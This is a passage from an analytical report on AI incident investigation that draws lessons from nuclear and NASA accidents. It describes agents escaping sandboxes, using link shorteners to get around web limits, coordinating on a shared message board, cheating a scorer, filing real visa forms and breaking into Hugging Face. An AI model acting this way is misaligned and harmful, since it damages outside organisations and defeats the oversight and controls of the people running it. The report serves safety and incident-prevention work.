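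Reporting also takes time, and some of the lessons may not be new. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent failures came from faulty test environments and that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented them. Thallam also thinks Congress could plausibly create a reporting system, and developers could use one while following the standards they already have. The missing fuses at Turkey Point were an elementary mistake too, but they were still worth reporting. To reduce the time reporting takes, Matias and Zhang propose shared infrastructure that makes reports easier to file and common standards for what they should contain, though no such standards exist yet for AI incidents.

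As of early December 2026, the rules cover the following events:

| Regime | Status | Events that harm nobody | Events inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Only deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes, if they meet the threshold |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Yes, if they meet the threshold |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | Essentially the same as California | Yes, if they meet the threshold |
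| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Arguably none, though non-binding guidance adds cybersecurity breaches | Unclear for models never placed on the market |
| White House task force | Declared an obligation, with no stated penalty | Yes for rogue behaviour; near misses unclear | Yes for models in testing; full scope unclear |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | Yes, including near misses | Yes |

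## How does one incident become a safety procedure?

Investigators need more than a report that something went wrong to know what to change. They preserve the evidence, rebuild the timeline, and work out which barriers held and why each of the others failed. They then choose a change, test it, and check some months later that it still works.

The visa applications that an Anthropic model sent to the State Department are a good example for tracing these steps, because they did little damage and involved only a few barriers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such events under "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The company considers them significantly less severe than earlier incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computers. It gives few details and names no agencies,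 partly at their request, so outsiders can reconstruct only some of what happened.

### Evidence and timeline

Investigators need an AI agent's logs after an incident, just as they need the wreckage after a plane crash. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep everything that the model and the software around it received and produced. This includes the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working through a task. Investigators also need the same version of the model, with the same settings and tools, to repeat the event.

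Companies delete logs to save money and protect privacy. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic normally kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days. If that limit had applied to the visa test, the company would have deleted the record of the May application by the end of June, about three months before anyone found it.

Investigators also have to search the right logs. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August, staff gathering material for METR came across the missed transcripts and found a fourth break-in. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found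 nothing else as severe.

For the visa case, most of the dates come from a State Department official quoted by Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The model submits one visa application |
| July | An Anthropic model sends a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police |
| August | The model submits 19 more visa applications |
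| Late September | Anthropic discovers the incidents |
| 8 October | Anthropic tells the State Department |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

The timeline includes the police tip because the tip seems to come from the same kind of test. Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, attributes both the tip and the applications to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that was doing tasks on various websites. The May application was therefore a precursor to the other two events, and Anthropic had about two months to learn from it before the tip.

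### Finding the barriers that failed

*Barrier analysis* is the simplest of the main tools. The investigator lists every safeguard between the hazard and the harm, and notes whether each one worked, failed or never existed. In the visa case, Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that a practice copy of the form should have kept the model away from the real one, but it did not load. The instructions barred the model from creating accounts and buying things. It is less clear whether they also barred it from submitting forms. This matters because a missing instruction needs a different remedy from one the model ignored. No monitor stopped the submissions, and a review found them only months later.

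The last barrier was the department's own handling of applications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that none of the applications had been processed when the incident came to light. The department's checks may have rejected incomplete forms, or its staff may just not have reached the applications yet. An investigator would have to find out which, because a lucky delay doesn't count as a barrier.

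A *fault tree*, which nuclear analysts use to calculate how a barrier might fail, also works backwards from something that has already happened. The investigator writes down what had to be true for the event to occur:

application sent = practice copy fails ∧ live form reachable ∧ model submits it ∧ nothing blocks it

The sign ∧ means "and", so removing any one of the four conditions would have prevented the event. But each condition has its own causes, often joined by "or", so that any one of them is enough. A practice copy can fail because a server is down, a link has expired or a page has changed. An engineer who fixes the server removes only one of these causes.

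Fault trees are good at finding combinations of faults, but they explain little about why an organisation allowed them to exist. Nancy Leveson designed *Causal Analysis based on System Theory* (CAST) to answer that question. CAST treats an accident as a failure of control over a whole system, which can happen even if every part does what its designer intended. Leveson also has a companion method for use before any accident.

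The analyst first states the loss, the hazard that led to it and the rules that should have controlled the hazard. The analyst then draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. For each person or group in it, the analyst asks what they were responsible for, what they did, and why it seemed reasonable given what they knew. After that, the analyst looks for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or pressure to finish quickly, and recommends changes.

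Asking this kind of question about Texas City soon shifts attention from the operators who overfilled the tower to why they did not know that this was dangerous. In the visa case, a CAST analyst would ask whether anyone received an alert when a practice copy failed, who decided to leave the live web open, and whether the test gave a model any credit for stopping and reporting that it could not finish. If it gave none, the scoring may have encouraged the model to find another form.

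CAST takes longer than the other methods and depends on candid interviews. A barrier list, which an engineer can finish in an afternoon, is probably enough for most near misses. CAST makes sense when an event could have been much worse, or when the same kind of event keeps happening after each fix.

### Should investigators look for a root cause?

Many companies end an investigation by naming a *root cause*, the underlying fault that set off everything else. A common way to find it is to keep asking why. The model sent the form because the practice copy had failed and the real one was within reach. If we then ask why the real one was within reach, the answer is that the test ran on the live web.

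Leveson objects that this questioning stops at an arbitrary point. Someone who asks why the model was trying to complete the task at all will arrive at its training, while someone else will arrive at a faulty server. People tend to stop at a cause they know how to fix or a person they can blame. Once they have named one, they feel they have dealt with the problem and leave the other conditions in place for the next event.

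Some incidents have no single cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company thought several changes to the model's training were responsible, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. An investigator who tested the changes one at a time might have found no fault with any of them.

The practice is still defensible. An investigation has to stop somewhere, and a list of thirty contributing factors can leave every department thinking the problem belongs to another. Some events also have one cause that matters far more than the rest. At Turkey Point, for example, installing the missing fuses was clearly the right repair. A deep cause may also lie behind many kinds of incident, so a developer that finds it can prevent more than one.

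These positions are mostly compatible, since an investigator can look for the deepest cause that somebody can change and still keep the other causes on the list. The serious mistake is to close the case after one repair, and a report form with only one box for the cause makes that mistake easier.

### Causes in an AI agent

Ezell and colleagues adapt these methods to AI agents by sorting the causes of incidents into three kinds. Investigators need different records to find each kind.

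| Kind of cause | Where to look | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, the software that connects the model to its tools | System documentation, logs of changes between versions, logs from the connecting software |
| Contextual | The task, the tools, the information the agent came across | The user's instructions, the web pages the agent read, tool permissions and error messages |
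| Cognitive | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Reasoning traces and the record of what the agent did |

A *cognitive error* here is a visible flaw in what an agent does. The term does not imply that the agent has a human mind. Cognitive errors are the last causes before the harm, and the system and the context make them more or less likely. In the visa case, the broken practice form was a contextual cause. Submitting the real form was an error of decision, or of understanding if the model mistook it for a practice form. Any habit of finishing tasks regardless of the consequences would be a system cause that started in training.

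When an AI system makes an error, it can be hard to tell from outside whether it misunderstood the situation or understood it and decided badly. In 2025, security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. The assistant may have mistaken the hidden instructions for its user's, or it may have recognised them as suspect and followed them anyway. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information which error had occurred, because they would have needed the assistant's reasoning traces.

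Traces are imperfect evidence because a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its answer. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide undesirable behaviour. A developer that trains on the traces may therefore make them less reliable for its own investigators.

The framework is a set of hypotheses to check, and it does not cover every cause. It is most useful as a reminder to consider several remedies, such as changing the context, which a website owner can do, or changing the training, which only the developer can do.

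### METR's call for independent inquiry

After the Hugging Face breach, METR proposed that AI companies log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth to learn why agents misbehave, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the questions METR thinks an inquiry should answer. These include which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive anyone, and what led to the behaviour, especially whether particular training runs had rewarded it.

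METR also asks whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. This resembles the nuclear analysts' question about escalation, except that AI investigators can answer part of it by experiment. METR therefore wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, recreate similar situations, interview staff and search the training data. They could also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

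One argument for this depth is that the 2026 incidents do not look like isolated faults. In May, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from leading developers acted against their users' intentions. In some, the agents faked results or covered their tracks. If training produces a general tendency to do such things, fixing individual test environments will not remove it. Anthropic's assessment of its four break-ins supports this. The contextual cause was that a partner had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet, while the models believed they were in a simulation. But Anthropic also found that the models tended to disregard or misread signs that the internet was real, and that they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

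Full inquiries could take weeks or months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. METR acknowledges this and suggests that shorter initial investigations could make the basic facts public sooner. Investigators may also be only partly independent. In its report on the Hugging Face breach, METR (2026) notes that OpenAI limited its review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the escape in late May. OpenAI's planned repairs were also out of scope, so METR could explain what the agents had done but not judge whether the repairs would work. METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

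Anthropic's later agreement gives METR wider access for an initial eight weeks, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who may share confidential information. The agreement helped even before METR had drawn any conclusions, because Anthropic found the fourth break-in while preparing the transcripts. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will handle such cases itself. OpenAI published it in September with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models.

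### Three rules from the visa applications

Suppose that Anthropic had found the first visa application in May. It could have written a rule about this website, about all live websites, or about any task that becomes impossible:

1. During tests, no agent may open the State Department's visa site.
2. During tests, no agent may reach any live website outside the company.
3. When an agent cannot complete a task as set, it must stop and report this instead of acting on a system that the task did not include.

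All three would have prevented the 19 applications in August if they had worked as intended. They differ in how they would have affected the later events, which involved other organisations.

In October, the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for test answers that did not exist. They looked for hidden pages, tried to inject commands into the site's database and posed as named members of Epoch's staff.

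| Rule | August: visa applications | July: police tip | October: Epoch's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the visa site | Prevents them | No effect | No effect |
| No live websites in tests | Prevents them | Prevents it | Prevents it, if agents have no way around the rule |
| Stop when a task becomes impossible | Prevents them, if the model obeys | Prevents it only if the task had become impossible | Conflicts with the instructions that the agents received |

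The website rule is too narrow. It would not have prevented the false tip that the police received in July, but it would have looked like a success in August, when the model would not have repeated its earlier mistake. Davis-Besse's managers chose a similarly narrow response when they repaired a relay and monitored one control system.

The rule about live websites covers all three events but applies only to tests. Some of the actions in Anthropic's report took place while its own staff were using the model for ordinary work, and customers use agents largely because agents can use the web. Extending the ban to these uses would make it far too broad. The rule about impossible tasks can apply wherever people use the agent. For example, if a customer's agent cannot log in to a supplier's website, the rule should keep it from placing the order with another company.

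Careless wording can also make that rule too broad. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 pages that fail to load, and in 990 cases it solves the problem harmlessly by trying again or reading another page. An order to stop at every failure would interrupt those 990 tasks to prevent 10 bad decisions, and people would soon switch it off. The wording above avoids most of these interruptions because it forbids only actions on systems outside the task, so the agent may still reload a page or read a different one. However, the agent must still judge which systems the task includes, and that judgement may be what failed in the original incident.

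In the October case, Trajectory Labs wanted to see how agents behave under that kind of pressure. Anyone running such a test has to suspend the rule about impossible tasks, which makes the rule about live websites more important. A developer would do best to adopt both of these rules and drop the one about the visa site.

### Why some fixes are stronger than others

Safety engineers rank fixes by how much has to go right for them to work. The best fix is to remove the hazard, because then nothing else has to work. The next best is a barrier, which leaves the hazard in place and has to stop it every time. An instruction is the weakest, because it relies on a person or model to remember and follow it in a situation its author may not have imagined.

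Invented numbers show the difference. Suppose practice forms fail 10,000 times a year and the model responds by submitting the real form in 1 per cent of cases:

- no fix: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 forms sent
- an instruction that prevents 90 per cent of these: 10 sent
- a filter that blocks 99 per cent: 1 sent
- no connection to the live web: 0 sent

An instruction and a filter together would let through one form in ten years only if they failed independently. Independent failures are unlikely with an agent that looks for a way around each barrier.

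Agents got past such barriers in 2026. Anthropic reports that its models used link-shortening services to get around limits in their tool for fetching web pages. Trajectory Labs tried to redirect its agents to a local copy of Epoch's website, but twice the agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and went back to the real site.

After the visa applications, Anthropic chose a stronger fix and cut live web access for internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This removes the hazard only if no connection is left, because a guarded connection is still a barrier that can fail. The agents that broke into Hugging Face started in an isolated environment with one remaining link, a service for fetching software packages, and they found a previously unknown flaw in it.

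Removing a hazard usually means giving up something useful. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents took action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests. Before resuming, it tightened limits on internet access, added monitoring while a test runs, and reviewed how it designs its tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes as controls on access, so they reduce the hazard without removing it. That may be the right choice if a test without any internet access would underestimate what a model can do, but it makes the institute dependent on its monitors.

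A simple check can also fail without anyone noticing. Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests, gave the target in one test an invented company name that turned out to belong to a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff normally check for such overlaps but missed this one because the site was not widely known. The models had internet access, and in a handful of runs they tried to break into the real site. A better name check would make a repeat less likely, but turning off internet access would have protected the site even when the check failed.

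Instructions are still useful because a developer can't remove hazards from websites and offices it doesn't control. When an agent works in a customer's browser, a well-trained habit of stopping may be the main safeguard.

### Testing the change and checking it later

AI developers can test a new rule directly because they can rerun an agent in the same situation. In the visa case, they could safely replace the real site with a copy, break the practice form on purpose, run the same model with the new rule, and count how often it submits an application through the copy.

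Rare behaviour makes this harder than it sounds. If the model originally sent the form in 1 run out of 100, then 100 clean runs are weak evidence that the rule helped, because a useless rule would produce the same result more than a third of the time:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model that still fails once in every 100 runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 clean runs. The tests should also include different forms and obstacles, such as a police website or an order page that demands a password, so that the developer can learn whether the fix works beyond visa applications.

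The model may also recognise that the site is fake, as Trajectory's agents did, and behave better than it would on the real web. This makes test results less convincing for an instruction than for a severed connection, which works the same way whether or not the agent suspects a test.

The later check is easy to neglect, because by then the incident is old and the people who investigated it have moved on. Developers should check whether the rule is still in force and whether anyone has made exceptions, and search recent logs for events that the rule ought to have prevented. They need to repeat the check whenever the model, its tools, the test or the staff change. According to Neely, Trajectory Labs found that a gap had opened in its oversight when a manager went on medical leave.

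### Two reports on the same agents

Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI published separate reports on the October events on the same day in November, though no law required either to do so. Each organisation had evidence that the other lacked. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events from the target's side and establishes that the agents reached no private data. Without it, readers would have had to trust Trajectory's own estimate of the harm. Trajectory could explain what it had told the agents to do, how they escaped the local copy and why nobody stopped them sooner. Readers would not have learned of the manager's absence from Epoch AI's report.

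Epoch drew three minimum standards from the incident for companies that test AI: they should get informed consent from a system's owner before testing on it, monitor the test while it runs, and publish a full report afterwards. If asked, Epoch could have refused or prepared a copy of its site. But testers can ask only if they know where their agents will go, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have expected an agent to reach the visa site. Monitoring directly addresses the gap at Trajectory if someone covers for an absent manager. A published report may help prevent harm to others, though it comes too late for the first victim.

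None of these standards is of the strongest kind in the engineers' ranking. A company could meet all three while its agents still had a live connection to the whole internet. The October events and the visa applications would have been prevented by a further standard requiring tests to run without such a connection unless the testers can justify having one.

Neely argues that voluntary reports like these will shape later regulation, much as Lloyd's Register, funded by insurers, assessed ships decades before governments regulated them. He acknowledges that two reports are little evidence for this, and that both organisations had reputations to protect. He thinks each was candid because it knew the other would publish.

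That pressure exists only when the victim notices the agents and can trace them to someone. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a series on agent activity on the public internet, includes an October case of what looked like agents searching historical newspaper archives. The model and operator were unknown.

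## Why do organisations see warnings and carry on?

An organisation can learn of a near miss, find out what caused it and still go on as before. NASA did this with two faults in its space shuttles, and each fault eventually killed a crew. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff let cybersecurity tests continue after one alert about the agents in them and restarted the tests after a second. The agents then broke into Hugging Face.

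### Two faults that NASA learned to live with

Each of the shuttle's booster rockets was built from segments joined end to end, with O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. The gas was not supposed to damage these seals. It did damage one on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, but the joint held, and engineers worked out how much rubber a seal could lose and still work. They came to accept damage within that limit. When later flights caused worse damage, they studied it and accepted that too.

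The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the standard for judging the next one. In Vaughan's account, each decision at NASA went through the proper reviews and looked reasonable to the people who made it, so nobody inside had much reason to notice how far the standard had moved. She did not think managers had broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

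On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because the boosters' rubber seals might close too slowly in the cold. NASA managers disputed the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Challenger took off at 36 °F (2 °C), 15 °F colder than any earlier launch, and broke apart just over a minute later, killing all seven astronauts. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that managers had expected the engineers to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove a launch safe.

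The engineers' evidence was less persuasive than it could have been because they concentrated on the flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights to the comparison. It found that heat had damaged seals on every launch below 61 °F, but on only four of the 21 launches at 61 °F or above. NASA had these records before the launch, but nobody had presented them clearly enough to settle an argument in one evening.

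Columbia's fault was more visible. Insulating foam fell from the shuttle's fuel tank on most flights, although NASA's original requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle. After years of safe returns, managers treated the damage as a repair job between flights. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters, and NASA kept flying. Three months later, foam from the same part of the tank hit Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers asked for better images of the wing, but managers dismissed their concern, partly because earlier flights had survived such strikes, according to the website New Space Economy. On 1 February 2003, seven years after Vaughan's book was published, Columbia broke up on its way home and all seven people on board died.

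Safe returns are weaker evidence than they seem. Before Challenger, seven flights had come back with heat-damaged O-rings. Suppose that such damage destroys a shuttle one time in three, or one time in ten. The chance of seven safe returns in a row would be:

(1 − 1/3)⁷ ≈ 0.06

(1 − 1/10)⁷ ≈ 0.48

Seven returns are fairly good evidence against a risk of one in three, but almost none against a risk of one in ten, which would still be far too high for a crewed spacecraft. This reasoning also assumes that the next flight will resemble the earlier ones, and Challenger's last launch was much colder.

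### Why survival feels like success

Psychologists have found the same mistake in people under no pressure to launch. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate the manager of a space project. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that chance had helped it avoid failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, and the manager whose mission failed significantly lower.

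In a second set of studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. A lower estimate could have justified the riskier choice, since a survived near miss is some evidence that such events escalate less often than feared. If Dillon and Tinsley are right, asking managers to write down a probability after each near miss may not correct the bias, because a manager could give the same figure as before and still act more boldly.

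Experience does not seem to prevent this. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a study in which 142 pilots read fictional accounts of colleagues who took off into doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments alone. The pilots judged the close calls much as they judged the safe flights, although the close calls had needed far more luck. They were only reading about other people's close calls, though, and a pilot who had been frightened in a real cloud might well be more careful.

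The bias also depends on how people frame the event. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people take more risks after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not occur, but take more precautions if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Reports that a seal "held despite erosion" and that gas "burned partway through a seal" could describe the same flight, but the second is more likely to lead to a repair.

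In AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, Sandman gives a simpler explanation, which is that people find near misses reassuring because most of them have never had a serious accident, so precautions seem unnecessary from their own experience. The AI industry is in the same position, and a developer whose agents have misbehaved many times without serious harm has had more chances than most to get used to misbehaviour.

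### Notes between agents

The events that led to the Hugging Face breach began at least two months earlier. OpenAI's technical report on the breach describes a training run on 8 May 2026 in which an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on the internet. The task was unintentionally impossible because the agent had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried without success to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages.

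On 12 May another agent could not find a file it needed, so it left a note in the same service asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, and the service gradually became a message board. By 26 May some agents had used the service to get onto the internet. Around that time, one of OpenAI's teams noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did next.

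OpenAI did not notice another early sign at the time. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found traces of it in September. As early as 13 May, OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to test for weaknesses. OpenAI had already disclosed that an agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential that day to look for a file, but researchers thought the probing went further than OpenAI had described. Neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing was part of the July breach.

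Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the probing a "clear warning sign". It would have been clear to anyone who saw it, but warnings that staff miss need a different remedy from warnings that they see and set aside. Better monitoring could have revealed the probing in May. A team had already found the message board, so better monitoring would not have helped there.

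### The alert of 27 June

In late June, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company ran it without some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. On 26 June, agents in one of these runs took administrator control of the package service.

The next day a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the internal network. The responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and to move through the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

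OpenAI has not published their reasons. ExploitGym tells agents to hack, so signs of an intrusion that would have alarmed anyone on an ordinary office network may have looked like part of the test. But the test gave each agent a particular target, and neither the message board nor the internal network was one.

The run went on for another week. Heavy agent activity crashed the package service late on 4 July. When responders looked into the crash the next day, they found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised and software that let agents run their own commands on the service. This time they took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July they closed the routes they knew about and brought a rebuilt service online. OpenAI also told the service's manufacturer about the flaw the agents had used.

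The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet realise that the message board existed or that the agents' communication mattered. Responders had identified the board eight days before the crash investigation, so the company had the information, but it had not reached the people deciding what to repair.

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight GMT on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. Like the relay at Davis-Besse, the repair dealt with the equipment that had failed, but the agents still shared a service and still had tasks they could not solve.

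### The breach and its discovery

On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. In less than 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrator access across several groups of machines, and they continued until 13 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its data. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs, but that alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. The two companies connected the agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and the companies compared evidence. OpenAI told the public on 21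 July. Four days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack.

OpenAI took about nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to recognise that its own agents were responsible, and it needed the victim's evidence to do so. An attack on a victim with poorer records might have taken much longer to trace, or might never have been discovered.

### What METR and Redwood found

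METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents behaved after the tests resumed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat on ExploitGym. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of the cheating.

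The agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the results look legitimate, because they mistakenly expected the automatic scorer to fail any agent that had obviously cheated. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents made a command appear to produce a false result, although the cases the investigators saw were trials that were easy to spot. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

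The early signs are harder to judge than they look in a list of dates. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem that affects every leading model, and most of the cheating it sees involves finding answers on public websites or in old versions of a program. Staff who see that kind of cheating every week have good reason not to raise an alarm each time, so they may overlook the rare case in which an agent looks for answers on somebody else's server. Vaughan's account of NASA fits this pattern well, although nobody outside OpenAI has shown that it explains the decisions made in May and June.

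The outside investigation could not settle that question. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, and Greenblatt says almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although the official review period began earlier. The agreement with OpenAI also excluded the safeguards and the quality of the company's own inquiry from the investigation. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. Outsiders therefore know much about how the agents behaved after the restart, but have to rely on OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the earlier warnings.

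### Signals that OpenAI could have measured

After the breach, OpenAI found several trends in the records of its training runs. In one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses, especially when their normal tools were not working. Sometimes this earned them a reward, which made the behaviour more likely. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a program. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit.

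The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level during training, but more serious ones, such as those sharing prohibited data, became much more common. Anyone tracking only the overall rate would have missed this increase. BP's injury rate had the same defect because it counted a cut hand and a death equally.

Another signal came from the test itself. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model has ever solved 198 of them, or 22 per cent. Those unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Dividing each group's share of the discussion by its number of tasks gives:

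(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work for longer. Both findings suggest that agents looked for forbidden routes mainly after the permitted ones had failed. But part of the effect could arise simply because an agent that solves its task quickly has no need to discuss it and no time left to find the board.

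ExploitGym says that some of its tasks may be impossible. Before a test begins, a developer can look for such tasks by checking which ones no model has solved, and then remove them or watch them more closely. This takes much less work than reading millions of transcripts. The 93 per cent figure was available only after agents had started using the board, but a developer could have listed the unsolved tasks without knowing about the board.

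OpenAI found the trends in training with methods it had improved after the breach, when it knew what to look for. In May, a team would have had to choose from many kinds of odd behaviour and decide to measure serious communication between agents. Once it had made that choice, though, it could have seen a steep rise without knowing about Hugging Face.

### The employees who warned

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The newspaper saw their emails. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees told the newspaper that the company added no further security measures.

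The employees' warning was general. It did not predict a message board or name a victim, and executives at a fast-growing company probably receive many requests for more caution. The employees worried that OpenAI could not properly judge what its models could do. A company can defend speed on safety grounds, since it needs test results before it can decide which safeguards a model requires, but that is a poor answer to this worry.

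The executives' answer may also have affected people who never saw the emails. Peter Madsen, a business professor who has studied NASA since the loss of Columbia, found that its staff recognised more near misses when leaders put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency, and also when leaders stressed how much the project mattered, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. If OpenAI's staff heard that the release date came first, the person on call on 27 June had less reason to stop a test, but no public evidence connects the two.

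A later dispute could make employees more reluctant to speak up. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who say it punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers fear that other safety staff will now be afraid to raise concerns. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues can see the dismissals but not the evidence behind them.

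### OpenAI's new procedures

In August OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It published a plan of action, part of which was already in force. The main changes are:

- An automated monitor reads agents' reasoning and actions during the training and evaluation of OpenAI's leading models. Earlier monitoring had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents.
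- The monitor should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.
- If the staff it pages cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- A scale of severity will determine which behaviour staff must pass to more senior people. It will cover unauthorised coordination between agents.
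- A written protocol will state who may pause a test, isolate systems, contact victims and approve a restart.
- High-risk agents lose direct and indirect access to the internet, apart from a service offering stored copies of web material for specific jobs. Two separate layers of network controls enforce this.
- During training, set thresholds will determine when staff must step in.

OpenAI also removed the package service from the environment where these agents run. In the engineers' ranking of fixes, this is the strongest because it removes the hazard. The stored-copy service and the monitor are barriers, while the pause rule depends on people following it.

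Some existing safeguards were left out of the tests. OpenAI instructs its customers' coding agents to stay within bounds, and in preliminary experiments these instructions cut attempts to break into outside systems during ExploitGym to less than 1 per cent of the earlier level. Leaving them out makes sense when testing an agent's maximum ability, so the sandbox for such a test has to be stronger than the one around a customer's agent.

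The pause rule changes who has to prove what. On 27 June the tests continued unless someone could show a need to stop them, which was the position that Boisjoly complained about on the eve of the Challenger launch. Now the tests stop unless someone can show that the alert is false. A simple comparison of costs supports this. A pause is worthwhile when:

chance of an accident > cost of the pause ÷ cost of the accident

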